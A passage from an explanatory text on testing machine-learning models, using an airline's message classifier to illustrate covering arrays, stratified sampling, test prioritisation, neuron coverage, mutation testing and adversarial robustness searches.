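| Delay | Plain | American | Web form | 1 |
| Delay | Negated | British | Social media | 2 |
| Delay | Sarcastic | Second-language | App | 0 |
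| Delay | Mixed | Indian | Email | 3 |
| Luggage | Plain | Indian | App | 2 |
| Luggage | Negated | Second-language | Email | 1 |
| Luggage | Sarcastic | British | Web form | 3 |
| Luggage | Mixed | American | Social media | 0 |
| Safety | Plain | Second-language | Social media | 3 |
| Safety | Negated | Indian | Web form | 0 |
| Safety | Sarcastic | American | Email | 2 |
| Safety | Mixed | British | App | 1 |

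Every pair appears exactly once. For example, sarcasm and Indian English appear together only in the third row. The airline now has to label 480 messages, 30 per cell.

The suite covers a much smaller share of the combinations of three levels. There are 10 ways to choose three factors, each with 4³ = 64 combinations of levels, which makes 640 triples. Each cell contains 10 triples, so 16 cells cover at most 160, or a quarter. One of the missing triples is sarcastic messages in Indian English that arrive through the app. If the app deletes emoji that the model needs to recognise sarcasm in Indian English, this suite cannot reveal the failure.

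Software testers accept such gaps because they assume that most failures need only a few factors to trigger them. This assumption is plausible for ordinary code. Suppose a faulty line runs only when a message comes from the app and contains a negation. The program will then fail on such messages whatever their subject or variety of English, so one test with both features is likely to expose the fault.

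For learned models this is still an assumption, and it may not hold, because a model adds up many small influences and its label changes only when the total crosses a boundary. Suppose the correct label normally leads by a margin of 1.0, and sarcasm, Indian English and a missing emoji each reduce the margin by 0.4. Any two leave a margin of 0.2, so the label is still correct. All three leave −0.2, so the model mislabels the message even though it passes every pairwise test.

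### Predicting the combinations nobody tested

Another approach is to predict the results for larger combinations from those for smaller ones. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, do this with a tool of the same name. They define a model's robustness under a combination of perturbations σ as

r(σ) = number of inputs labelled correctly under σ / number of inputs.

With three perturbations, each at strength 0 to 5, there are 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the inputs unchanged, 15 use one perturbation, 75 use two and 125 use all three. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations that use at most two perturbations and predicts the results for the other 125.

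If the perturbations acted independently, the tool could predict their combined effect by multiplication. In an example from Arif and colleagues, three perturbations applied separately give robustness of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so all three together would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Because perturbations may interact, the tool instead trains a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees, on the results for at most two perturbations. The forest predicts from the perturbations' strengths whether the model will label an input correctly.

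This method doesn't depend on the software testers' assumption. In the example above, the three pairs have robustness of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If the pass threshold is 0.55, every pair passes and the triple fails, even though its result is perfectly predictable. So evidence that TestifAI predicts well doesn't show that testing pairs is enough.

Arif and colleagues evaluated the tool on handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions that might be duplicates. They ran every combination to find the true results, then compared those results with the predictions. They report an aggregate error of less than 7% for combinations of three and four perturbations, with 60% to 80% fewer model runs.

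The detailed results are a little less favourable. Over 90% of the errors for individual combinations were within 0.1, but that figure covers all 216 combinations, including the 91 that the tool had already run. If all the larger errors were among the 125 predictions, they could affect about one in six of them. Testers most need accurate predictions in the region where all three perturbations have a strength of at least 3, but the error in average robustness there reached 0.109, so a prediction of 60% could mean a true figure of about 50%.

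Skipping the triples saved 58% of the model runs. The tool can also stop a test early once its results settle, which raised the saving to 62–83% on the four image tasks but made no difference for the questions. Choosing small combinations first also seems to be a good strategy, because the forest's predictions were worse when Arif and colleagues trained it on the same number of combinations drawn at random.

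TestifAI assumes that the tester can name the perturbations, divide them into a few levels and apply them together. This works for blur and brightness but only partly for the airline's messages, because software can add typing errors to any message but can't turn British English into Indian English as reliably. The method also assumes that results for one and two perturbations capture most of the interactions. When this is doubtful, Arif and colleagues suggest testing a modest number of combinations of three, which improved the predictions in their tests. They also used real results for these triples to choose the forest's settings, so a team that runs no triples can't tune the tool in the same way.

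Another assumption is that the combined perturbations leave the correct label unchanged, and the tool relies on experts to ensure this. Arif and colleagues tried to exclude bad images with an automatic measure of image realism, but on small photographs, a person could identify one image and not another with the same score. Someone therefore still has to look at the strongest combinations.

### Rare cases or representative ones

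A quarter of the messages in the airline's 16 cells concern safety and a quarter are sarcastic, although customers seldom send either kind. Rostamzadeh and Wiesbrock would disagree about whether this is a good test suite.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that average accuracy depends mostly on common inputs. A system that is 99% accurate may have severe weaknesses in the other 1%. The average also doesn't reflect the situation in which an error occurs, such as whether pedestrians are near a stop sign that a car fails to detect. They therefore want testers to look for rare cases that could do serious harm, and to check whether some groups of people suffer more of the failures. Their paper contains no experiments, but the results for collapsed lungs support their argument, because the model did worst on untreated patients even though its overall score looked respectable.

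Wiesbrock says a test suite should include critical and ordinary situations in proportion to how often they occur, and gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and reports 86%. Neither figure matches the accuracy to expect in Germany, which would be 90.7% because there are about three dogs for every four cats. Wiesbrock makes the same objection to combinatorial testing, which includes about as many rare kinds of input as common ones.

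In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose favouring test inputs that are both common in use and likely to make the model fail. They cite a study of traditional software in which about a third of the bugs would each have taken some 5,000 years of normal use to appear, and consider it unwise to spend the whole testing budget on such bugs. They also acknowledge that tests drawn in proportion to use are inefficient at finding failures. The paper is a research plan and reports no results.

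That proposal ignores how much harm a failure does. If 5,000 copies of a program are running, a failure that occurs on average once in 5,000 years of use will happen about once a year. This hardly matters if the program misprints a date, but it matters if someone dies. Rostamzadeh and colleagues are right that frequency alone shouldn't guide a search for failures, though as Wiesbrock points out, the results of such a search don't give the failure rate in use.

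The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Wiesbrock considers a system that misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million. With equal numbers of both, it could meet an average limit of one in 100 million, but Wiesbrock requires it to meet the limit for each group separately. Testers who have to measure a rare group separately need more examples of it than a proportional sample contains.

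### Sampling by stratum

The airline can get both kinds of information by dividing its messages into strata, groups that it samples separately. It takes extra messages from the rare but important strata, then reweights the results. If Wₕ is the share of messages in use that belong to stratum h, and the model mislabels kₕ of the nₕ messages tested there, the estimated overall failure rate is

p̂ = W₁(k₁/n₁) + W₂(k₂/n₂) + … .

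Suppose 2% of messages are about safety, and the model mislabels 20% of those and 4% of the rest. The true failure rate is 0.98 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 4.3%. The table shows what the airline could expect from three ways of dividing 1,000 labels. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, in percentage points.

| Other messages tested | Safety messages tested | Failure rate before reweighting | Failure rate after reweighting | Standard error, overall | Standard error, safety |
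|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0.64 | 8.9 |
| 800 | 200 | 7.2% | 4.3% | 0.68 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 500 | 12.0% | 4.3% | 0.86 | 1.8 |

A proportional sample includes only 20 safety complaints, too few for almost any useful estimate of the rate among them. Increasing their number to 200 makes that estimate three times as precise and barely affects the precision of the overall estimate. With an equal split, the airline would need about 1,800 labels instead of 1,000 to estimate the overall rate as precisely as the proportional sample does.

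The airline has to find the safety messages as well as label them. If 2% of messages are about safety, a person or a program has to sort through about 10,000 to find 200. The weights can also be wrong, but the airline can then redo the sum with new ones, as for the hip fracture model, without labelling anything again.

Reweighting also requires the messages within each stratum to be a fair sample, so an example that a tester invented because it looked difficult doesn't belong in the calculation. The suite must also contain messages from every stratum that occurs in use with more than negligible probability, a condition Wiesbrock also sets for reweighting old results. The 16 tested cells don't meet this condition if each of the 1,024 cells is a separate stratum, because the other 1,008 have no tests. The airline could combine cells into larger strata, but the suite still wouldn't contain a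 fair sample of the messages in each one.

It therefore makes sense for the airline to build the suite in two parts: a stratified sample to estimate failure rates, and the covering array and invented examples to look for failures. It should report the results of the two parts separately.

Even the correct failure rate doesn't measure harm. Suppose mislabelling a safety complaint does 50 times as much harm as any other error. The expected harm per message is then 0.02 × 0.20 × 50 = 0.20 units from safety complaints and 0.98 × 0.04 ≈ 0.04 units from everything else. Safety complaints therefore account for more than 80% of the expected harm, although they are only 2% of the messages. The factor of 50 is a judgement, so the airline should set it in advance, like the pass thresholds.

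### Deciding which inputs to label

The airline may have millions of unlabelled messages but be able to afford to label only 500. Hu, Guo and colleagues surveyed 90 papers on this problem in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing* and found that researchers were pursuing different goals, often without naming them clearly. A tester looking for failures wants the messages on which the model does worst, while one estimating accuracy wants messages on which it does about as well as on the whole collection. A good sample for finding failures will therefore make the model seem much less accurate than it is.

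The simplest way to find failures is to start with messages on which the model is unsure. The model's plain uncertainty about a message is

1 − (the highest probability).

DeepGini, a well-known alternative, uses all the probabilities:

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … ).

If the model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one message, that message's plain uncertainty is 0.5 and its DeepGini score is 0.62. For a second message with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the values are 0.1 and 0.185. Both methods rank the first message ahead of the second.

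The original study of DeepGini found that it worked better than more elaborate methods. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with new code, 39 methods and 100 separately trained models for each of four tasks. They ordered the test inputs as each method recommended and scored how early the model's errors appeared. A random order scores about 50%. The table shows results for test sets that mix clean inputs with corrupted ones, such as blurred images or text with typos. The first row is the approximate maximum score, calculated from the models' accuracy. It is below 100% because a model's errors can't all come first.

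| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Everyday objects | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 97% | 86% | 82% | 90% |
| Plain uncertainty | 88.1% | 72.3% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| DeepGini | 87.8% | 72.4% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Distance-based surprise | 69.7% | 71.5% | 57.9% | 65.2% |
| Neuron coverage, one version | 45.0% | 45.4% | 46.5% | 30.8% |

The replication confirmed that DeepGini beats more complex methods, but simple measures of the model's uncertainty do just as well. Distance-based surprise, which measures how far an input's activations inside the network are from those of the training examples, took more than 17 minutes to sort the digits, while DeepGini took about a second. Most versions of neuron coverage, which favours inputs that activate more of the network, did little better than a random order, and some did worse.

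DeepGini's score also depended on how realistic the test inputs were. The original study used adversarial examples, and DeepGini scored over 98% on digits. With ordinary corruptions, its score fell by more than 10 percentage points. Weiss and Tonella point out that an attack usually stops as soon as the model predicts the wrong label, when its confidence is low, which makes the error easy for DeepGini to find.

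The benefits for retraining were small. On the mixed digits, retraining with randomly chosen inputs raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.5%, and using DeepGini's choices instead added another 0.9 points. On clean inputs, DeepGini's advantage over random choice was at most 0.2 points. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which random selection did better than purpose-built methods once more than 70% of the available inputs came from a shifted distribution. They also found that about half of the retraining studies measured improvement on the same pool that supplied the new training examples, which makes the method look better than it is.

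Ranking by uncertainty puts confident errors last. If the model is 98% sure that "Wonderful planning, only my suitcase reached Delhi" is praise, anyone who labels only the top of the list will miss it. The airline can reduce this risk by using uncertainty to divide the messages into strata. Suppose it has 10,000 messages and the model is unsure about 1,000 of them. The airline labels 250 randomly chosen messages from each group and finds errors in 30% of the unsure group and 2% of the confident one. That gives it 80 failures to study, while a random sample of 500 from all the messages would contain about 24. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 4.8%, and its standard error is slightly smaller than for the random sample, 0.85 percentage points instead of 0.96.

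In more advanced versions, which Hu and colleagues call active testing, a second model estimates which inputs are likely to produce large errors, and the tester samples those more often. The correction is the same in principle, so an input that was ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much in the estimate.

Of the 90 papers, which date from before the end of 2023, 85 considered only classification, in which a model chooses from a fixed list of labels. A language model that writes a reply to a customer has no short list of probabilities to put into these formulas, so the airline would need another way to guess which replies are wrong. Until it has a method that works on its own messages, random sampling within strata is the safer choice.

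## Measuring whether a test suite is thorough enough

The airline needs a reason to stop adding tests when it does. An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a test suite is thorough enough. For the covering array, the criterion was that the list of cells had to contain all 160 pairs of levels.

Many criteria give a score. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that such a score, f, should have three properties:

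- Adding tests never lowers it. If suite Y contains every test in suite X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). Testers call this monotonicity.
- The order of the tests makes no difference.
- It has a known maximum, so a tester can see how much remains to be done.

The count of pairs has all three properties. Adding a cell cannot remove a pair already counted, reordering the cells doesn't change the count, and the count cannot exceed 160. A useful criterion must also give higher scores to suites that find more failures, which is much harder to establish. For example, the share of the alphabet that appears in the airline's test messages has all three properties, but a suite with all 26 letters could still miss almost every failure.

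### From lines of code to neurons

For ordinary programs, the best-known criteria measure code coverage, the share of a program's parts that run during the tests. The parts may be lines, or the branches a program can take at each decision. Suppose the airline's function for removing web addresses first checks whether a message contains one. If every test message does, the branch for messages without an address never runs, and the suite cannot reveal a fault there. This gap in coverage shows the programmer that the suite needs a message without an address. Full coverage would not prove the function correct, though, because the function might still remove only the first address from a message that contains two.

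Code coverage says very little about a neural network. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and a single message can run nearly all of it. What differs from one message to the next is the numbers. A network consists of units called neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. In 2017, DeepXplore, the image generator that Riccio and Tonella later examined, introduced neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that a suite activates. For a suite T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

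NC(T) = (number of neurons in N whose activation exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons in N).

Suppose a tiny network has four neurons, A to D, and the threshold is 0.5. These activations are invented:

| Message | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food was great." | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| "The food was poor." | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "The food was not poor." | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

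The first message activates only A, so coverage is 1/4, or 25%. The second activates only B and raises coverage to 50%. The third activates A and B again, so coverage stays at 50%, and by this measure it adds nothing. Yet it is the only message with a negation and the only one that activates A and B together, and the model may go wrong when both are active.

The score also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same three messages cover all four neurons. Neuron coverage doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct, so the suite would get the same score if the model mislabelled every message.

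Later criteria divide the network's behaviour more finely. Several first record the range of values each neuron produces on the training data.

| Criterion | What the suite has to cover |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Each of k equal sections of every neuron's training range |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Values above and below every neuron's training range |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Values above every neuron's training range |
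| Top-k neuron coverage | Every neuron, as one of the k most active in its layer |
| Surprise coverage | Each of a series of levels of difference from the network's activity on the training data |
| Causal coverage | The links through which one neuron affects another, as far as tests can reveal them |

If neuron A's training range was 0 to 1 and k is 10, the three messages cover three of its ten sections. The negated message would therefore add to coverage, but so would any other message that produced a value in a new section, however easy the message was.

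### The argument for neuron coverage

In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe the assumption behind this research. It combines two premises:

1. A suite that activates more of the network explores more of the model's behaviour.
2. A suite that explores more of the model's behaviour finds more failures.

Something similar is true of code, because a faulty line can do no harm until it runs. But a neural network has no such line for a test to run, so both premises need evidence.

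Many early studies looked instead at whether testing led to a more robust model, as testers hoped. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers for *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each, which gave them 100 models including the originals. They then compared eight coverage criteria with measures of robustness, including the CLEVER score, which estimates how much someone must alter an image to change the model's label.

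Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER robustness score, between −0.16 and −0.29. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every model for a given type of image, so the differences in coverage came from the models. The correlation shows that a network is not more robust because a fixed suite activates more of its neurons, but not whether a suite with higher coverage finds more failures in a given network.

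In a second comparison, they measured how much the adversarial examples raised coverage and how much retraining on them raised robustness. They found no positive correlation between the two increases for any coverage criterion. One explanation they offer is that a retrained network may differ so much from the original that it is effectively a new model.

Harel-Canada and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in 2020. As Kim and colleagues summarise that study, pursuing higher neuron coverage could produce less natural inputs, and coverage sometimes had a negative correlation with finding faults. The experiments used small images, so Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) tried a more realistic task in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*

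Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested a network that finds people in photographs of crowds. They altered the photographs and recorded a failure when the network did much worse on the altered version than on the original. In some trials, they also required the altered photograph to have higher coverage. They then retrained the network on the failures, which improved its performance by an average of 26% to 64% relative to the original network, depending on the type of alteration. They found no evidence that the coverage requirement helped.

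### A score that falls when tests are added

One response was to design a better criterion. A threshold discards information because activations of 0.51 and 5.0 count the same. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, which uses the activations themselves and has no settings to choose. It measures how much each neuron's output varies across the suite and how different neurons' outputs vary together.

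For a single neuron, the measure is the variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. For two neurons i and j, it is their covariance, cᵢⱼ, which is far from zero when they tend to rise and fall together or in opposite directions. A layer with m neurons scores

NLC(layer) = (sum of |cᵢⱼ| over all i and j) / m²,

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. The variances are included, because cᵢᵢ is the variance of neuron i.

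Kim and colleagues show with four numbers why this is not a sound adequacy criterion. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Two more tests give +5 and −5, and the variance becomes

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

Adding the two tests lowered the suite's score by more than a third. The new tests may still be more useful than the old ones if they lie near the point where the model changes its answer.

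Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this problem and proposed updating the score only when a new test raises it. But then the same four tests can get different scores depending on their order. If the tests with outputs of +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two don't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding the larger outputs raises it to only 62.5.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of image order by feeding the same test images to three networks in 20 random orders. On small photographs of everyday objects, the lowest score was between 0.8% and 4.2% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.5% and 10.4%. A team comparing two suites could easily mistake a gap of that size, caused only by image order, for a real difference between the suites.

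Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so the airline can't tell from a score of 3.1 whether to keep testing. Although the score is supposed to reflect every layer, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every network the researchers examined, because its outputs varied most. They suggest reporting each layer separately, which would fix the imbalance but not the other problems.

When a criterion divides activations into fixed regions, the order of the tests doesn't affect the score and adding tests can't lower it, because a region that one test has covered stays covered. The score also has a maximum, although some regions may be impossible to reach. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure with the same properties might be possible, perhaps one based on the volume the activations occupy, but it could take a lot of computation and be hard to interpret.

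### Varied inputs and wrong answers

Most of this research concerned images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven criteria on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. Their experiments are relevant to both premises.

To test whether coverage reflects failures, the researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model had labelled correctly. They made one set of altered copies that the model still labelled correctly, which they called noise, and another set that it labelled wrongly. On Llama-2, adding the wrongly labelled copies raised neuron boundary coverage from 45% to between 62% and 68%, depending on the attack method. This increase alone is not strong evidence that coverage detects errors, because it has to be compared with the increase from adding noise. The table gives the increase in coverage, in percentage points,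 from adding each set.

| Criterion | Models like Llama-2: noisy / wrong | Models like BERT: noisy / wrong | Models like T5: noisy / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Neuron boundary | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Strong neuron activation | 21.8 / 22.6 | 19.4 / 20.1 | 20.6 / 20.9 |
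| Causal | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Nearly all of the increase in coverage came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. Ren and colleagues report that the errors added 0.32% coverage on average, although their printed totals give 0.28%. Many of these differences were statistically significant, so coverage does rise with errors, but far too little for a tester to use it to judge which suite contains more of them. Only neuron coverage on models like Llama-2 showed a clear gap.

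The premise that activation reflects the range of behaviour had more support. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two other suites, one the same size and one larger, each made by repeatedly altering a small subset of the originals. As they expected, the original suite scored highest and the smaller altered suite lowest in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on text-generation tasks. The larger altered suite usually scored below the original even though it contained more texts, so the scores did not depend only on the number of tests.

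In some of the exceptions, the score could not rise because it was already at its maximum. With a threshold of 0.25, the original texts activated every neuron in BERT, and so did the two less varied suites. Neural Coverage was unreliable because adding the wrongly labelled copies could lower its score. On Llama-2, the score fell from 0.180 to as little as 0.162, as we would expect from the example with four numbers.

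This evidence for coverage depends on the expected order being correct, which Kim and colleagues had already questioned. Yuan and colleagues used a similar comparison with images, treating thousands of noisy copies of 100 photographs as less diverse than the full test set. Kim and colleagues recreated such copies from 100 randomly chosen photographs and found almost the same pattern of activity inside the network as for the full set. Copies of 100 photographs that the network treated alike gave a pattern that differed from the full set's about 200 times as much. A small subset can therefore be quite diverse in how the network responds to it, and a criterion that gives it a high score may be right.

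Another experiment avoids most of this difficulty. Ren and colleagues took 2,500 texts with one label, then added 2,500 more with either the same label or a different one. Coverage rose as expected in 30 of 33 comparisons, with the highest score for the suite containing two labels. If the airline's messages already had labels, it could count the positive, negative and neutral ones instead of measuring coverage. Coverage would be more useful for a large collection of unlabelled messages.

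### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

The best case for coverage rests on uses other than measuring how good a finished test suite is. Guo and colleagues describe using it to choose which inputs to label and to guide a program that generates new ones. Neuron coverage did poorly at choosing inputs in Weiss and Tonella's comparison, but the results for generating inputs are more encouraging.

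A coverage-guided generator repeatedly takes a text from a queue, alters it, and runs the model on the altered version. If the model's answer changes, the generator saves the altered text as a failure. If the answer stays the same but coverage rises, the generator adds the altered text to the queue for further changes. This focuses testing on texts that make the network do something new.

Ren and colleagues gave this loop 1,000 starting texts and let it generate 10,000 new ones.

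| Guide | Failures among 10,000 generated texts |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more failures than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All three criteria together found 456 more, a 29% improvement. The extra computation took about four and a half minutes on these classification tasks, but more than two hours on text-generation tasks.

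Part of the improvement may come from the queue, which let the guided program alter a text several times, while the random method seems to have altered only the starting texts. Repeated synonym swaps and tense changes make a text more likely to confuse the model, and also more likely to lose its original meaning. A fairer comparison would return randomly chosen texts to the queue as often as the guided method does.

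Even so, a team that already generates tests automatically could reasonably try coverage as a guide, if people check a sample of the failures. Measuring coverage requires access to the network's activations, so the airline could not use this method on a commercial model it can reach only through the supplier's website.

### Putting faults in on purpose

Mutation testing takes a more direct approach to judging a suite. A programmer makes many copies of a program, puts a small fault into each, and runs the tests. A suite detects a faulted copy, or mutant, if at least one test passes on the original and fails on the copy. Then

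mutation score = mutants detected / (mutants made − mutants that behave exactly like the original).

If the airline changes its function to remove only the first web address and every test still passes, the suite needs a message with two addresses. Unlike coverage, the mutation score depends on the tests' expected results, because a test can run the faulty line without detecting the fault. Rehan uses the same idea with faulted prompts for software agents.

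Panichella and Liem explain that the method relies on two hypotheses about ordinary programs. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small faults resemble real ones. The second is that tests which detect small faults will also detect most complicated ones.

With a learned model, researchers can put the fault in three places:

- The training data. They might give some messages the wrong labels or leave some out, then train a new model.
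- The training code. They might remove a layer from the network's design before training.
- The trained network. They might change some weights or delete neurons, with no need to retrain.

Of two tools from 2018, MuNN changes only trained networks, in five ways, while DeepMutation can also change the training data and the training program. The later DeepCrime inserts faults that imitate mistakes developers commonly make.

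For the airline, a faulted model might be one trained with the wrong label on every tenth message that contains a negation. If this model gets the same result on the suite as the original, the suite probably has too few tests of negation, or its tests of negation are too easy.

### When retraining alone changes the result

Testers who put a fault in the data or the training code must then retrain the model, and retraining changes a model even without a fault. Suppose the airline trains its original model five times, and the five versions pass 186, 188, 189, 190 and 191 of the suite's 200 tests. Five versions trained on the wrongly labelled negations pass 185, 187, 188, 189 and 190. (These figures are invented.) If the airline had trained each model only once, it might have compared 191 with 185 and concluded that the suite had detected the fault, or compared 186 with 190 and concluded that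 the wrong labels had improved the model.

The solution, which DeepCrime also uses, is to decide statistically whether a suite has detected a fault. Testers train several copies each of the original and faulted models, run the suite on all of them, and count the fault as detected only if the two groups' results differ by more than retraining would explain. By that standard, the airline's suite did not detect the wrong labels. It clearly would have if the faulted models had passed between 168 and 174 tests.

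The method therefore takes a lot of computation. A hundred kinds of fault with five models each would require 500 training runs, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Changing the weights of a trained network takes much less, but such changes are less like real faults.

Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to make 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them. The researchers then altered the images slightly, bringing them closer to the point where the original model would change its answer, but not past it. The altered images detected 46. Yuan and colleagues had treated such images as a weak suite because the model gets no more of them wrong than it does of the ordinary images. The difference of two is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the result suggests that a suite on which a model makes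 no new errors can still be good at detecting faults after the model changes.

The score of 44 out of 101 is harder to judge, because some of the 57 undetected versions may behave so much like the original that no reasonable suite would detect them. Even for ordinary programs, no general procedure can decide whether two versions always behave alike.

### What a faulted model represents

Panichella and Liem object that much of this is not mutation testing. If training examples are tests, as in their analogy with test-driven development, then changing the labels changes the tests, whereas mutation testing is supposed to change the program and leave the tests alone. Only changes to a trained network clearly fit the definition, and many of those are unrealistic because a training algorithm follows strict rules and will not duplicate a layer halfway through.

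They also doubt that the two hypotheses apply. A mutant of an ordinary program is made by adding one known fault to a program that passed its tests. The airline's original model already mislabels some messages, and nobody knows how close it is to a correct version, so a change to its weights is not clearly a fault. It is also unclear what counts as a small change, since retraining with no deliberate change may alter the model more than some mutations do.

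The objection about training data matters less to the airline than the others, because wrong labels are a real and common problem whatever the exercise is called. If a model trained with wrong labels for negations gets the same test results as the original model, the airline learns that the suite misses that fault. The doubts about realism are more serious. A mutation score of 80% means that the suite detected 80% of the faults deliberately put in. It estimates the share of real faults the suite would detect only if the chosen faults resemble real ones. Kim and colleagues point out that there is no comprehensive collection of real neural network faults to check this against.

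A low score may also be hard to act on. When a mutant survives, a programmer can usually write the missing test by reading the changed line. Panichella and Liem note that how to do this for a model is an open question, because new tests must be realistic as well as sensitive to the fault. The airline can make this easier by choosing faults that match failures it already worries about. For example, it could remove every message in Indian English from the training data, retrain the model several times, and run the suite. If the results don't change, it knows to collect more test messages in Indian English.

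## Testing against deliberately chosen inputs

The failure rate p applies to inputs as they arise in use. But some inputs come from people who want the model to be wrong. Suppose the airline lets customers upload photographs of their suitcases, and an image classifier labels each one "damaged" or "intact" so that the airline can pay small claims automatically. A customer with an intact suitcase gains if the model labels it damaged, and may alter the photograph until it does.

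The airline now needs to know how often the model fails on photographs that customers take in the ordinary way, and whether any photograph in a permitted set makes it fail. It can estimate the first from a fair sample. A single failure is enough to answer yes to the second. In their survey of image recognition, Wang and colleagues cite a German specification that names the two properties separately: corruption robustness for unintended changes, such as blur, and adversarial robustness for deliberate ones.

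### Local robustness

To ask the second question precisely, the airline has to define the permitted set. The usual choice is the one in the definition of local adversarial robustness: every image x′ within a distance ε of a given photograph x. The model is locally robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for all of them. How demanding this is depends on how the tester measures distance. Two measures are common:

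- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

If someone changes 100 pixel values by 3 levels each, the L∞ distance is 3 and the L2 distance is √(100 × 3²) = 30. If they change one value by 30 levels, both distances are 30. A model may therefore be robust under one measure but not the other.

A model can be locally robust at an image and still label it incorrectly, so researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images where the model is both correct and locally robust.

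### Why random changes miss failures

Altering a photograph at random many times can miss a failure of local robustness, as a very simple classifier shows. The classifier multiplies each of 10,000 brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 255, by either +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the photograph "damaged". For one photograph of an intact suitcase, the total is −2,000. The permitted set allows each value to change by at most one level, which nobody would notice.

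If the tester raises or lowers each value by one level at random, most of the changes cancel out. The total typically moves by about √10,000 = 100, and the chance that it rises by more than 2,000 is less than 1 in 10⁸⁶. The model would almost certainly pass a billion random trials. But someone who knows the multipliers can raise every value whose multiplier is +1 and lower every value whose multiplier is −1. The total then rises by 10,000, five times as much as necessary, and the model labels the suitcase damaged.

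Real networks are more complicated but show a similar gap. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) added artificial snow and fog to photographs. Random versions hardly affected the classifiers, but versions that a program had adjusted to cause errors produced confident mistakes, even though the adjusted snowflakes were fainter than the random ones.

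### How a search works

Most searches use the same mathematics as training, except that the weights stay fixed and a program changes the pixels to increase the loss:

1. It starts from a random image in the permitted set.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. It changes the image by a small step in that direction.
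4. If the new image lies outside the permitted set, it moves the image back to the nearest point inside.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, perhaps a thousand times, and checks whether the model's label has changed.

For the L∞ distance, one step is

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ))),

where α is the step size and Proj is the move back into the permitted set. With the simple classifier above, a single step in this direction finds the failure.

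If the search finds an image that the model mislabels, and a person confirms that the correct label has not changed, the airline knows that the model is not locally robust there. If the search finds nothing, the model may be robust, but the search may also have stopped too soon, reached a local maximum of the loss when a higher one was nearby, or started where the loss is too flat or jagged for the gradient to be useful.

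A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on the search used to find adversarial examples. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a published defence, a technique meant to make a model resist adversarial examples, that had a robust accuracy of 32.32% under its developers' search. A second search reduced the figure to 8.16% and a third to 0.71%. A pass therefore means only that a particular search, with a particular number of steps and starting points, found no adversarial example. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, because a better search can only lower it.

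### Thirteen defences that failed

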